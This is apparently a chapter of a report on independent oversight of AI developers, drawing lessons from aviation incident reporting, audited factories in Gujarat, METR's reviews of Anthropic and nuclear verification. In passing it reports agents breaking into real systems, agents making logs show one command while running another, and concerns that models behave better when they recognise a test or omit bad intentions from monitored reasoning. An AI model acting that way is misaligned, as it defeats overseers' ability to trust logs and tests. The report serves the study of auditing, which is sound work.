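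The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, set up a safety reporting programme in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which had expertise in aviation but no power to punish anyone, took over collecting the reports. NASA still runs the programme, the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which has received more than two million reports from pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew.

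A pilot who strays from an assigned altitude, for example, can report it to NASA. Analysts read the report and may call the pilot with questions. They then remove names and other identifying details, and return the part of the form with the pilot's name as proof of filing. NASA warns the FAA or others about urgent hazards and puts many of the anonymised reports in a public database.

The pilot gets limited immunity in return. If the FAA learns of the mistake some other way, it can still find that the pilot broke a rule, but it will not impose a fine or suspension as long as the pilot filed within ten days, the mistake was inadvertent, and the pilot had no violation in the previous five years. The protection does not cover crimes or accidents. These limits matter for AI because a break-in at a real company looks more like an accident than a near miss. The sighting at OpenAI in late May would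 have suited such a report much better.

In 2007 the FAA and the airlines went further with the Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing programme (ASIAS). Airlines contribute flight recorder data and employee reports. MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, holds the data and analyses it for a board of government and industry representatives. Under the programme's agreements, the FAA sees combined results and may not use the data to punish an airline. Each airline can compare itself with the industry average without seeing a named competitor's figures. Analysts can also find hazards that look like bad luck to any one airline, such as a runway where several carriers' crews keep getting the same ground-proximity warning.

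### How much safer it made flying

The number of crashes these programmes prevented is hard to estimate. Flying in the United States became far safer while they operated. An industry and government team that used such data reported that the risk of dying on a commercial flight fell by 83% in the decade to 2008. American passenger airlines then had no major fatal crash from February 2009 until January 2025. But over the same decades airlines also installed better collision and terrain warnings and improved their training, and there is no comparable country that made those changes without the reporting programmes.

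The hazards that people corrected after reading the reports, such as confusing charts and similar flight numbers, are better evidence than the number of reports. NASA warns that the number cannot show how often something happens, because people choose whether to file. A rise may mean more mistakes or more pilots who want the immunity.

The crash that ended the long run shows that reporting incidents does not ensure that anyone acts on them. In January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington's Reagan airport, killing 67 people. Federal accident investigators then found that helicopters and commercial planes had come within roughly a nautical mile of each other there, with less than 400 feet between their altitudes, 15,214 times in about three years. The data already existed before the crash, but the FAA had not acted on it.

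### What AI would need for a copy

As a start, METR has proposed that companies log such incidents systematically and open the most serious to deeper investigation, according to The Decoder. Aviation had several advantages that would be hard to reproduce for AI.

Anonymity is harder to give AI developers than pilots. NASA can hide one pilot among hundreds of thousands, but only a handful of companies train the most capable models. A report that 1,200 agents had built a message board would identify OpenAI to anyone in the industry, even if it left out the company's name. Individual engineers could have more protection, since a large company has many of them. SB 53 already protects some employees who report serious dangers, but it gives the developer no immunity.

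AI also has no obvious equivalent of NASA's role in aviation safety. CAISI has the expertise, but it belongs to the department that took Fable 5 offline in June. METR cannot punish companies, which helps it win their confidence, but it also cannot promise them immunity, and it gets access only when they invite it. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates aviation accidents independently of the FAA and decides what to examine, whereas Wijk and colleagues had to work within a scope that OpenAI had agreed to.

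Pooled data would need common definitions. Airlines can compare flights because their recorders measure altitude and speed in much the same way. Anthropic's first search found break-ins in six of 141,006 runs, about one in 23,500, while UK AISI found unsanctioned actions in ten of 122, about one in 12. These rates don't show how dangerous the tests were relative to each other, because the two organisations counted different things under different conditions. UK AISI gave its agents internet access and counted any action outside the task that affected real people or organisations. Anthropic was looking for unauthorised access to real systems, in tests where most runs may never have reached the internet.

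Investigators also need logs they can trust. At OpenAI, agents worked out how to make the log show one command while the system ran another. A shared database of AI incidents would need logs that models cannot reach or alter.

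## Independent auditors and who pays them

An independent auditor who reads a company's evidence in confidence could get round much of the secrecy problem, if people could rely on the auditor's report. But companies usually choose and pay their own auditors, so an auditor who reports bad news may lose the client. The best evidence on how much this matters comes from audits of polluting factories in western India.

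### Factories that hired their own auditors

Since 1996 the state of Gujarat has required many polluting plants to submit an environmental audit every year. An audit firm visits the plant three times, measures pollutants in its wastewater and chimney gas, and reports to the state regulator. Under the old system, the plant chose the firm and paid it.

Some auditors were evidently selling reports without taking all the measurements. Plants and auditors told researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees, about $200. Doing the work properly at a textile plant cost about 40,000. This happened under rules that looked strict. Auditors needed technical qualifications, had to renew their certificates every two years, and could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row. The regulator could strike off anyone who filed false reports.

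Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement with the regulator's help. About half of the 473 plants in their sample stayed under the old system. For the rest, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Engineers from independent colleges then made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings. In the second year, pay also depended on accuracy, ranging from 35,000 rupees for the least accurate quarter of auditors to 52,500 for the most accurate half.

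Near the end of the experiment, the engineers also repeated readings at plants under the old system, where auditors did not expect the checks. Auditors had reported that 93% of these plants were within the legal limit for suspended particulates, a harmful part of smoke, but the engineers found that only 41% were. Auditors had placed 73% of the plants at between 75% and 100% of the limit, but the engineers found only 19% there. A reading in that range keeps a plant legal without looking suspiciously low.

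Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29% of readings as compliant. The new system cut that to about 5%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not come from hiring better auditors.

Average pollution at the plants also fell by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary), mostly in waste water and at the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the limits barely changed. This makes sense because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit, so those plants had the most to fear from an honest report. The size of the drop is less certain than the effect on auditors, because a few plants in the comparison group had extremely high readings. When the researchers capped the top 1% of readings, the estimated drop shrank to 0.11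 standard deviations.

### What carries over to AI

The researchers made all the changes at once, so they could not measure each one's effect. Paying auditors for accuracy probably helped, because they began reporting noticeably higher pollution when it started. The changes also reinforce each other. Without repeat readings, a plant can still bribe an auditor it did not choose, and repeat readings help less if auditors need a reputation for leniency to win clients.

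Gujarat had several advantages that AI lacks. Its auditors measured milligrams per cubic metre with standard equipment, but there is no agreed unit for the risk that a model will sabotage its developer's work. If two AI auditors disagree about that risk, whoever pays them cannot tell which one has earned the accuracy bonus. Gujarat also had 42 audit firms in the first year, enough to assign them at random, whereas few organisations can assess a leading AI model. Gujarat's regulator also acted on what it learned. In the year before the experiment, about a tenth of the plants had their water or electricity cut off at least once.

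Repeat measurement would be the easiest part to copy, since another team could rerun the tests behind many of a developer's claims. If an outside body reran a random fifth of a company's tests, and the company had misreported ten results, there would be an 89% chance that the sample included at least one of them. Anthropic's comparison of eight other models in June would have suited such a check.

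### METR reads Anthropic's sabotage report

The most detailed public record of an outside audit in AI concerns Anthropic and METR, the non-profit that later agreed to review Anthropic's summer break-ins. In October 2025 Anthropic published *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), which concluded that the risk of sabotage from the company's models was very low but not fully negligible. Sabotage here means harmful actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute to a later catastrophe, such as planting hidden weaknesses in code or corrupting the training data of later models.

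According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the reviewers could read the unredacted report, a separate internal review of it, samples of data from tests of the models' behaviour, and the evidence behind an earlier decision about how autonomous Claude Opus 4 was. METR also asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, for instance that nobody had trained the model in a way that would hide an ability.

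Anthropic had to correct one of its answers, which said that training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. This matters because safety staff read that reasoning for signs of bad intentions, and a model penalized for writing them down may learn to leave them out. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. The first answer was probably an honest mistake, but Anthropic might not have found it if an outsider had not asked.

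METR agreed that the risk was low, though it trusted some of the arguments less than Anthropic did. It thought Opus 4 might pursue bad goals without putting them into words, and might behave better when it recognised a test. A draft of the review listed six significant problems and 17 minor ones. The published version listed three significant and nine minor problems, partly because Anthropic had fixed some of those in the draft.

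Anthropic's redactions were small, and mostly hid details of how it trains its models and filters their data. METR considered them justified. The reviewers often had to take the company's word, which was a more serious limit. They wanted to interview employees who had not seen Anthropic's official answers, but interviewed only one before publishing. They also could not verify Anthropic's estimates of how much its computing had grown between models.

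The review does not mention payment. METR relies mainly on donations and says it takes no money from AI companies for its evaluations, although these companies give it free access to models and computing credits. Anthropic read the review before publication under a nondisclosure agreement, and METR reported that the company changed nothing.

### More access, more redactions

The next review, of Claude Opus 4.6, was more critical. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) again agrees that the risk was very low, but objects that Anthropic's main evidence about the model's ability to work alone was a survey of 16 employees. METR added that it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident, so its verdict rested partly on public evidence. This time Anthropic could veto the review. It did not, but METR reworded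 one minor point to reveal less about the model's training.

In May, METR (2026) accepted Anthropic's claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic had relied on a staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the claim if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence. It agreed because of its own tests and because nobody had publicly reported the model automating a key field. Anthropic then revised its report, but METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) still found the conclusion inadequately supported.

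In October, Anthropic began giving a METR team employee-like access, according to its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Six METR employees moved into Anthropic's offices. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions, but EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that it can require them to remove certain sensitive findings.

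The new terms did not cover every later review. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), published on 20 October, followed the old ones. The reviewers had read only Anthropic's internal report, and the company could have vetoed what they wrote. They called their work "relatively lightweight", which is helpful because a company could otherwise cite such a review as though the reviewers had inspected its systems.

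Two weeks later METR published a much deeper study of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it did this because the information could help other developers move faster. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

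METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models in mid-July was low but, awkwardly for the company, finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the early warning threshold for automated research.

Readers could check less of this study than of METR's first review, even though the reviewers had seen far more. This is hard to avoid, since the most informative evidence about a company's research may also be what its competitors most want to see. But METR acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and outsiders cannot judge whether METR chose the right one. Regulators cannot judge this either unless they receive the full version, so a private audit does not by itself give developers and regulators a shared record.

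### What each kind of access can test

Auditors can have three broad kinds of access to a developer. With query-only access, they send prompts to a model and read the answers, much as a customer does. With internal access, they can examine or alter the model itself, for instance by inspecting its weights, training it further or switching off its safeguards. With documentary access, they read records such as test logs and meeting minutes, and interview staff.

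Auditors who can only query a model can test whether a safeguard blocks a particular attack. GAO's investigators needed only ordinary subscriptions to show that four chatbots would help plan an attack. But queries alone cannot reliably show whether a model that refuses to design a weapon is able to design one. To test that, auditors need internal access, so that they can remove the refusals and try as hard to get the design as a determined person who had stolen the model would. Government testers have sometimes had versions of models with the refusals removed.

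Auditors need documents to tell whether a company followed its own release procedure, or whether it ran ten tests and published the best three, because neither kind of access can show this. METR found the mistake about training pressure by questioning Anthropic, and could hardly have found it by questioning the model. Documents alone also have limits. In June, Katie Moussouris judged Amazon's finding from a report, apparently without rerunning the experiments.

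A company can also withhold damaging documents from an auditor. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that auditors assume the worst when a company refuses access without a good reason. An auditor who has seen a list of the company's tests can do this fairly, but outsiders can't tell whether a result was withheld or never existed.

### Four levels of assurance

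Brundage and colleagues also propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to describe how much an audit can rule out. Their cost estimates are rough.

| Level | Length | What the auditor can examine | What may still go unnoticed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model through queries, with some safeguards on or off; a few documents and interviews | Any deliberate concealment; gaps between paperwork and practice | $300,000–$600,000 |
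| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Some of the model's internals; sample logs; computing records; records of decisions; staff in several departments | Problems in areas nobody sampled; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models and any process or decision, with continuous monitoring | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
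| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Hardware and tamper-evident logs, with short-notice inspections by several teams | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

They recommend the first level as a minimum for advanced AI and the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they thought the third might be possible by early 2027 with heavy investment, and the fourth by late 2027.

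METR's 2025 review was closest to the first level, although METR relied mainly on documents and ran no tests specifically for it. The access its staff received in October 2026 looks closer to the second level. But an audit at that level takes months, and METR published its November study three weeks after Anthropic announced the arrangement.

The proposal is weakest on how auditors are paid. Brundage and colleagues would forbid companies from paying their own auditors only at the third level and above. At the second, they rely on measures such as waiting periods for people who move between auditors and AI companies, limits on an auditor's dependence on any one client, and published terms. Gujarat had similar safeguards, including a limit on how long a firm could audit the same plant, and auditors still made up readings. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors,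 but their proposal would leave companies paying for the audits that are feasible today.

Several people who wrote the paper work for organisations that assess AI systems, including METR and Apollo Research, so they have an interest in more auditing. This is no reason to reject the scale, which makes it harder for an auditor to overstate what a brief inspection shows.

Deeper access also makes leaks more likely. An auditor who works for competing companies could carry secrets between them, even unintentionally. METR is in this position because Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in the pilot behind its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors use monitored devices or work on the company's premises, and that contracts make them liable for breaches. They also suggest dividing the work so that no single auditor sees everything.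 This would reduce the damage from a leak, but auditors could miss a problem that shows up only when their findings are combined.

### An auditor that depends on access

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. SE Gyges doubts that METR would meet the independence rules for accountants, and adds that it has too few staff and that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has.

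METR's record is better than this suggests. It publicly called Anthropic's evidence inadequate and thought the company might have passed a warning threshold, and a captured auditor would have had good reason to keep quiet about both. But METR has also repeatedly agreed with Anthropic that the overall risk was low. Both an honest auditor and a timid one would say that about a fairly safe model, so its agreement doesn't show which kind METR is. Duflo and colleagues could tell honest auditors from dishonest ones because somebody else repeated the readings, but no second auditor appears to have repeated METR's work inside Anthropic.

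Paying auditors from a central pool, as in Gujarat, would do little to make METR more independent of Anthropic, because METR depends on the company for access rather than fees. METR needs that access for its research, and Anthropic can withdraw it. Random assignment would solve this if there were enough qualified auditors, but there are so few that it might produce an honest report from people who did not understand what they were examining. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes.

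A smaller step would be to let somebody other than Anthropic's managers appoint the auditor for a fixed term. One candidate is the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic and help choose its board. *Anthropic Risk Report* (by the blogger thezvi, 2026) notes that the trust may request an outside review of the company's risk reports but had not done so for the August report. If the trust or a regulator appointed METR for three years, Anthropic's managers could not end the arrangement after one unfavorable report.

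Anthropic is working with other evaluators, including SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture. By Anthropic's own criteria, an evaluator should not hold shares in the company it evaluates or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture may have trouble meeting the second condition. In December 2025, it formed a joint business group with Anthropic to bring Claude to Accenture's clients, so a harsh audit could hurt a product that Accenture helps to sell.

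### What the law requires

The public can't make up for weak audits by reading what companies publish. Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index scores AI companies out of 100 on how much they disclose about their models. In the December 2025 edition, 13 companies averaged 41, down from 58 in 2024, though some of the criteria and the companies covered had changed. IBM scored 95, xAI and Midjourney each scored 14, and Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all scored below 50. The index does not test whether the disclosures are true or whether the models are safe.

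European rules come closest to requiring outside evaluation. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to have qualified independent evaluators test their most capable models. They may skip this if a model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if they look for a qualified evaluator early and cannot find one. The second exception is realistic, given how few evaluators there are, but it gives companies little reason to help the field grow. The code is voluntary, and Meta refused to sign it. Companies that don't sign must show the European Commission in some other way that they comply with the AI Act.

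California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish their approach to using outside assessors and to disclose, with each new model, how far outsiders were involved, but it does not require an audit. A stricter California bill, SB 1047, would have required an audit every year from 2026, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, was amended late and now follows SB 53 closely.

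No federal law requires independent audits of advanced AI models. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill in September 2025 that would make developers submit such models to a Department of Energy testing programme before release. That would replace the company's chosen auditor with a government one. The bill will lapse unless Congress passes it before its term ends in early January. For now, the federal government relies on the audit pledges in September's White House accord. Developers still choose who inspects them under the accord, the European code and the two state laws.

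## Measuring together without revealing secrets

Some secrets are too sensitive to show even to an independent auditor, such as the design of a nuclear weapon, or the questions a weapons laboratory would use to test whether an AI model could help build one. The two sides may still be able to agree on a measurement and share only the result. The United States and the Soviet Union did this in 1988, after years of argument over explosions that only the Soviets had measured up close.

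### How big were the Soviet tests?

In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground nuclear tests to a yield of 150 kilotons, the energy of 150,000 tons of TNT. Neither country ratified it, but both said they would keep to the limit. From 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that several Soviet tests were a "likely violation", which the Soviet government denied.

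The disputed tests took place near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan. American analysts estimated their yields from seismic waves that reached instruments outside the Soviet Union. They measured the waves on a magnitude scale, where each whole unit means ground motion ten times as large. To convert magnitude into yield, they needed explosions of known yield, and most of those were American tests in Nevada.

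Seismic readings from tests in Nevada were a poor guide to the size of tests in Kazakhstan. The hot rock deep beneath Nevada absorbs much of the energy in the short seismic waves that analysts relied on. Semipalatinsk, the test site in Kazakhstan, sits on old, cold rock that lets more of that energy through, so the same bomb looks bigger there.

Suppose, in round numbers, that a 150-kiloton explosion has a seismic magnitude of 5.7 in Nevada and 6.0 in Kazakhstan, and that a tenfold increase in yield adds 0.75 to the magnitude at either site. An analyst who applies the Nevada rule to the Kazakh reading will overestimate the yield by a factor of 10^(0.3/0.75), or about 2.5. The table shows how the estimated yield of a legal 150-kiloton test changes as the uncorrected difference between the sites grows.

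| Uncorrected difference in magnitude | Estimated yield of a 150-kiloton test |
|---|---|
| 0 | 150 kilotons |
| 0.1 | 200 kilotons |
| 0.2 | 280 kilotons |
| 0.3 | 380 kilotons |
| 0.4 | 510 kilotons |
| 0.5 | 700 kilotons |

People who thought the Soviets were cheating estimated their largest tests at 260 to 800 kilotons, according to the University of Alaska Geophysical Institute's *Nuclear Test Detection*. Lynn Sykes and Ines Cifuentes, seismologists who disputed the charge, concluded that the seven largest Soviet explosions between 1976 and 1982 were nearly identical in size, at close to 150 kilotons. The similar sizes suggest that the Soviets were testing up to a limit, but the limit could have been 300 kilotons and the sizes would still have been similar. To find the limit, Sykes and Cifuentes used surface waves, which travel mostly through the crust and lose less energy in the hot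 rock below.

In *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests*, Evernden and Marsh (1987) likewise blamed the accusations on a failure to allow for differences between the two sites. The CIA had already changed its method in 1986, which cut its estimates of Soviet yields by about a fifth, but the administration did not withdraw the accusations.

The administration had a fair point about accuracy. Even after a correction for the rock, a single measurement from outside the country could be wrong by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction, so the true yield behind a reading of 150 kilotons could be anywhere from 100 to 225. Analysts can reduce random errors like this by averaging many tests, but a wrong assumption about the rock affects every test in the same way, so more measurements from far away would not have exposed it.

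American officials wanted to measure Soviet explosions on site, using a method called hydrodynamics. *Test ban compliance*, an article in *Science*, calls this "the alternative seized upon" after officials judged remote seismology inadequate. Van der Vink and Paine argued that opponents of a test ban had misrepresented the uncertainties in seismic methods and then falsely presented them as a fatal flaw. If they are right, some officials did not want the technical question answered, because an answer would have removed an obstacle to a treaty they opposed.

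### Two explosions in 1988

In 1987 senior scientists from American and Soviet weapons laboratories met in Geneva to help the diplomats. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Lab-to-Lab* recounts that the two sides decided to compare their measurement methods by using them together on real explosions, in what they called the Joint Verification Experiment.

The first explosion took place in Nevada on 17 August 1988 and the second at Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan, on 14 September. Soviet and American scientists took equipment to each other's test sites, so each side measured both bombs. The Americans lowered an electrical cable into a hole near the one that held the bomb. The shock wave crushed the cable as it spread through the rock, and instruments on the surface timed how quickly the cable shortened. A larger bomb drives a faster shock wave, so the timing gave the yield.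 Both countries also recorded the explosions on seismometers, and each told the other the yields of five earlier tests.

Neither side had to show the other its bomb, but the cable could pick up electrical signals from the first instant of the explosion and reveal something about the bomb's design. The treaty rules that followed allowed the use of equipment to block those signals.

American seismologists now had a Soviet explosion whose yield both governments had measured at the test site. Sykes and another seismologist, Göran Ekström, estimated the yield again from seismic waves alone. Their figure was close to the on-site results reported in the press, which were all between about 110 and 125 kilotons. The uncorrected rule in the example above would have put a 115-kiloton explosion at 290 kilotons.

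The experiment did not directly settle the old accusation, because nobody could use the cable to measure a bomb that had exploded in 1980. Analysts could only reinterpret the old seismic records using the new calibration, which came from one explosion and covered one part of a large test site. The Soviets also knew well in advance which test the Americans would measure, so keeping that one under the limit showed nothing about their other tests. The argument over methods continued too. Supporters of seismology could say that their estimates had matched the cable measurement, but nobody would have known this without the cable, as its supporters could reply.

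Even so, the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *TTBT Fact Sheet* (2024) credits the experiment with leading to ratification on 11 December 1990. That June, George H. W. Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev had signed new rules that let the two countries exchange data and measure each other's larger tests, including seismic monitoring of any test with a planned yield above 50 kilotons. The experiment had shown that visits to make such measurements were workable. But relations had improved so much by 1990 that the two countries might well have found another way to agree.

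The Soviet Union held its last nuclear test in October 1990, seven weeks before the treaty took effect, so the Americans never used their new right to measure a Soviet test. The experiment is therefore good evidence that joint measurement can help two distrustful governments reach an agreement, but it doesn't show how well joint measurement detects cheating afterwards.

### Objects that nobody may look at

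An outsider can measure an explosion without seeing the bomb, but a treaty that limits the number of warheads is harder to check. Inspectors need to know that a sealed container holds a real warhead rather than a dummy, but its owner will not let them look inside. Radiation detectors alone do not solve this, because a detailed reading can reveal the warhead's materials and how they are arranged.

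An information barrier is a device that compares a secret reading with agreed criteria and shows only a pass or a fail, for instance with a green or a red lamp. From the late 1990s, the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency worked on such devices to check whether a container held more than an agreed mass of weapons-grade plutonium. But any large enough lump of weapons-grade plutonium would pass, even if it had never been part of a warhead.

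Each side also has reason to distrust a device built by the other. The warhead's owner fears that it will store or transmit the secret reading, while the inspectors fear that the owner has rigged it to show green.

One remedy is to build ten identical copies of the measuring device. The inspectors choose one at random for the measurement and take the other nine apart. If the owner has rigged one copy, there is a 90% chance that it will be among the nine. The inspectors must still be able to recognise the tampering, and they usually cannot examine the tenth copy afterwards because its memory may hold the owner's secrets.

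### A comparison that reveals only a difference

*A Zero-Knowledge Protocol for Nuclear Warhead Verification* (Glaser, Barak and Goldston, 2014) proposed a way to avoid recording the secret at all. It borrowed from cryptography the zero-knowledge proof, in which one person convinces another that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

The inspectors first need a reference warhead that they believe is real, perhaps one they pick at random from a deployed missile. They want to know whether a second object is identical to it. A machine fires neutrons through each object at detectors on the far side, which would normally produce a picture of the inside, like an X-ray.

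To prevent this, the owner secretly gives every detector a starting count. Suppose a real warhead lets 300 neutrons through to one detector and 700 to another. The owner starts the first detector at 700 and the second at 300. If the object is real, every detector in the bank finishes at about 1,000, so the inspectors see a blank picture and do not learn the original 300 or 700. If a dummy lets 400 neutrons through to the first detector, it finishes at about 1,100. Counts of this size usually vary by about 32 from chance, so a difference of 100 is unlikely to be chance.

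The variation could reveal information, because the count on a detector that received 700 neutrons would vary more from run to run than the count on one that received 300. So the owner also varies the starting counts at random, by just enough to make the final counts look alike.

The owner could still cheat by choosing starting counts that suit the dummy. To guard against this, the owner prepares two banks of detectors, and the inspectors decide at random which goes behind the reference warhead and which behind the other object. A bank prepared for the dummy gives an uneven picture if the inspectors put it behind the reference warhead. An owner who cheats has a 50% chance of escaping detection in one round, but only about a 3% chance over five rounds.

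Glaser, Barak and Goldston tested the idea in computer simulations of a harmless object, and could tell when some of its tungsten was missing or had been replaced with lead. Researchers later built a physical version that compared patterns of small metal cubes. Neither test shows that the method would work on a live warhead at a military base, where a slight misalignment could make two identical objects look different. A misalignment could also reveal secrets, because the picture stays blank only when everything matches.

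The method also depends on the reference warhead being genuine. If the owner presents a dummy as the reference, then a hundred more identical dummies will all pass the test.

### A classifier for nuclear questions

Anthropic and the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which looks after American nuclear weapons, had a similar problem. They wanted a classifier that could recognise requests to Claude for help with a nuclear weapon. The NNSA knew which questions were worrying but could not share classified material with Anthropic, which in turn could not hand over its users' real conversations.

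The NNSA began testing Anthropic's models in 2024. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reported that Anthropic did not disclose the findings because of their sensitivity. After a year of tests in a secure environment, the agency wrote a list of risk indicators, signs that distinguish a conversation about weapons development from one about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. It kept the list at a classification level that Anthropic's staff could access, and they used it to build a classifier.

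To test the classifier, Anthropic used examples from the NNSA to generate synthetic prompts (invented questions) that contained neither side's secrets. There were more than 300, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. Anthropic ran the prompts through the classifier, the NNSA checked the labels, and the two sides repeated the process to improve the classifier.

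Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI* reports that in preliminary tests the classifier detected 94.8% of the prompts about nuclear weapons, flagged no harmless ones, and labelled 96.2% of all prompts correctly. Readers can estimate the mix of prompts in the test from these figures. Since there were no false positives, every mistake was a missed weapons prompt. Mistakes made up 3.8% of all prompts and 5.2% of weapons prompts, so weapons prompts must have been about 73% of the total. In a set of 300, that would mean about 220 weapons prompts, of which the classifier missed 11 or 12, and only about 80 harmless ones.

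It is encouraging that the classifier flagged none of the 80 harmless prompts, but its true rate of false alarms could still be almost 4%. Even a much lower rate would matter in real use, because very few people who mention nuclear weapons are building one. Suppose one nuclear conversation in 1,000 is worrying, and the classifier catches about 95% of those but wrongly flags 1% of the rest. Out of 100,000 conversations, it would flag about 95 worrying ones and about 1,000 harmless ones, so more than nine out of ten flags would be false.

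The classifier produced false alarms when Anthropic used it on a share of Claude's traffic. During a period of news about the Middle East, it flagged people who were only discussing current events. Anthropic corrected this by adding a second step that reviews several flagged conversations together, which gave enough context to recognise them as harmless. The company has not published the rate of false alarms in real use.

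More encouragingly, the classifier also flagged alarming prompts from Anthropic's own testers, who did not know it was running. They had not designed their prompts around the NNSA's list, so this was a more independent check than the synthetic test. But Anthropic did not say how many prompts they sent or how many the classifier missed.

The synthetic prompts showed both the NNSA and Anthropic how the classifier treats a few hundred invented questions, but each still relies on the other for the rest. The NNSA can't see what real users ask, so it can't tell how many dangerous conversations the classifier misses. Anthropic can't tell whether the NNSA's list of indicators leaves out something important, because the agency may have had to omit the most sensitive ones.

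Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a specialist in nuclear safety, doubts that the classifier is needed. She called Anthropic's promise "security theater" and argued that the classifier is moot if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets, according to the AI Now Institute's *Anthropic Has a Plan*. Her argument is strong against the idea that a model might reveal a classified design, but weaker if the danger is that a model helps somebody find, combine and correct public information. The NNSA's tests of Claude should bear on this question, but outsiders can't see the results.

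This kind of cooperation also depends on the wider relationship between the developer and the government. Although nobody had suggested that the classifier was at fault, the Energy Department, which includes the NNSA, began reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic in March 2026 after President Trump told agencies to stop using the company's technology (Salem, 2026, *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*).

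### Private tests on private models

Synthetic prompts are only a substitute for the secret questions. If an agency sends the real ones to a developer's servers, it risks spoiling them for later tests. Developers could instead give the agency a copy of the model, but few would hand over something so valuable. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that existing methods are particularly poor at protecting evaluators' secrets.

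A possible solution is a secure enclave, a part of a computer that even the computer's owner should be unable to look into. While the enclave runs, the computer's chip encrypts everything in the enclave's memory. The chip also computes a fingerprint of the loaded software, a short code that changes if anyone alters the software. It signs this fingerprint with a secret key that the manufacturer builds into each chip. The developer and the evaluator each check that the fingerprint matches the software they agreed on. The developer then sends in the model, and the evaluator sends in the questions. After the test, the enclave releases the agreed results and shuts down.

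OpenMined, a non-profit that builds privacy software, tried this with UK AISI and Anthropic in 2024, using stand-ins for the secrets. GPT-2, an old public model, replaced one of Anthropic's models, and five rows from a public set of biology questions replaced UK AISI's confidential ones. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, reports that the process took 28 minutes. The computers needed just over one minute, and people spent the rest agreeing on what to run, even though everyone whose approval was needed was on the same call.

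In August 2026, OpenMined, Google and several partners announced the first such tests with real secrets on both sides. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit, tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with prompts that no model had processed before. The prompts came from a safety benchmark run by the industry group MLCommons and covered subjects such as cyberattacks, self-harm, and chemical and biological weapons. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a second test with its own private prompts about content that would be harmful in Singapore. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the evaluators could not see the model's weights, and Google could not see the prompts or the answers.

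*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 study by Xu and others that found strong evidence of leaked benchmark data in about half of the 31 models it examined. Many of these leaks may be accidental. An enclave is well suited to preventing accidental leaks because nobody at the developer ever has a readable copy of the benchmark questions.

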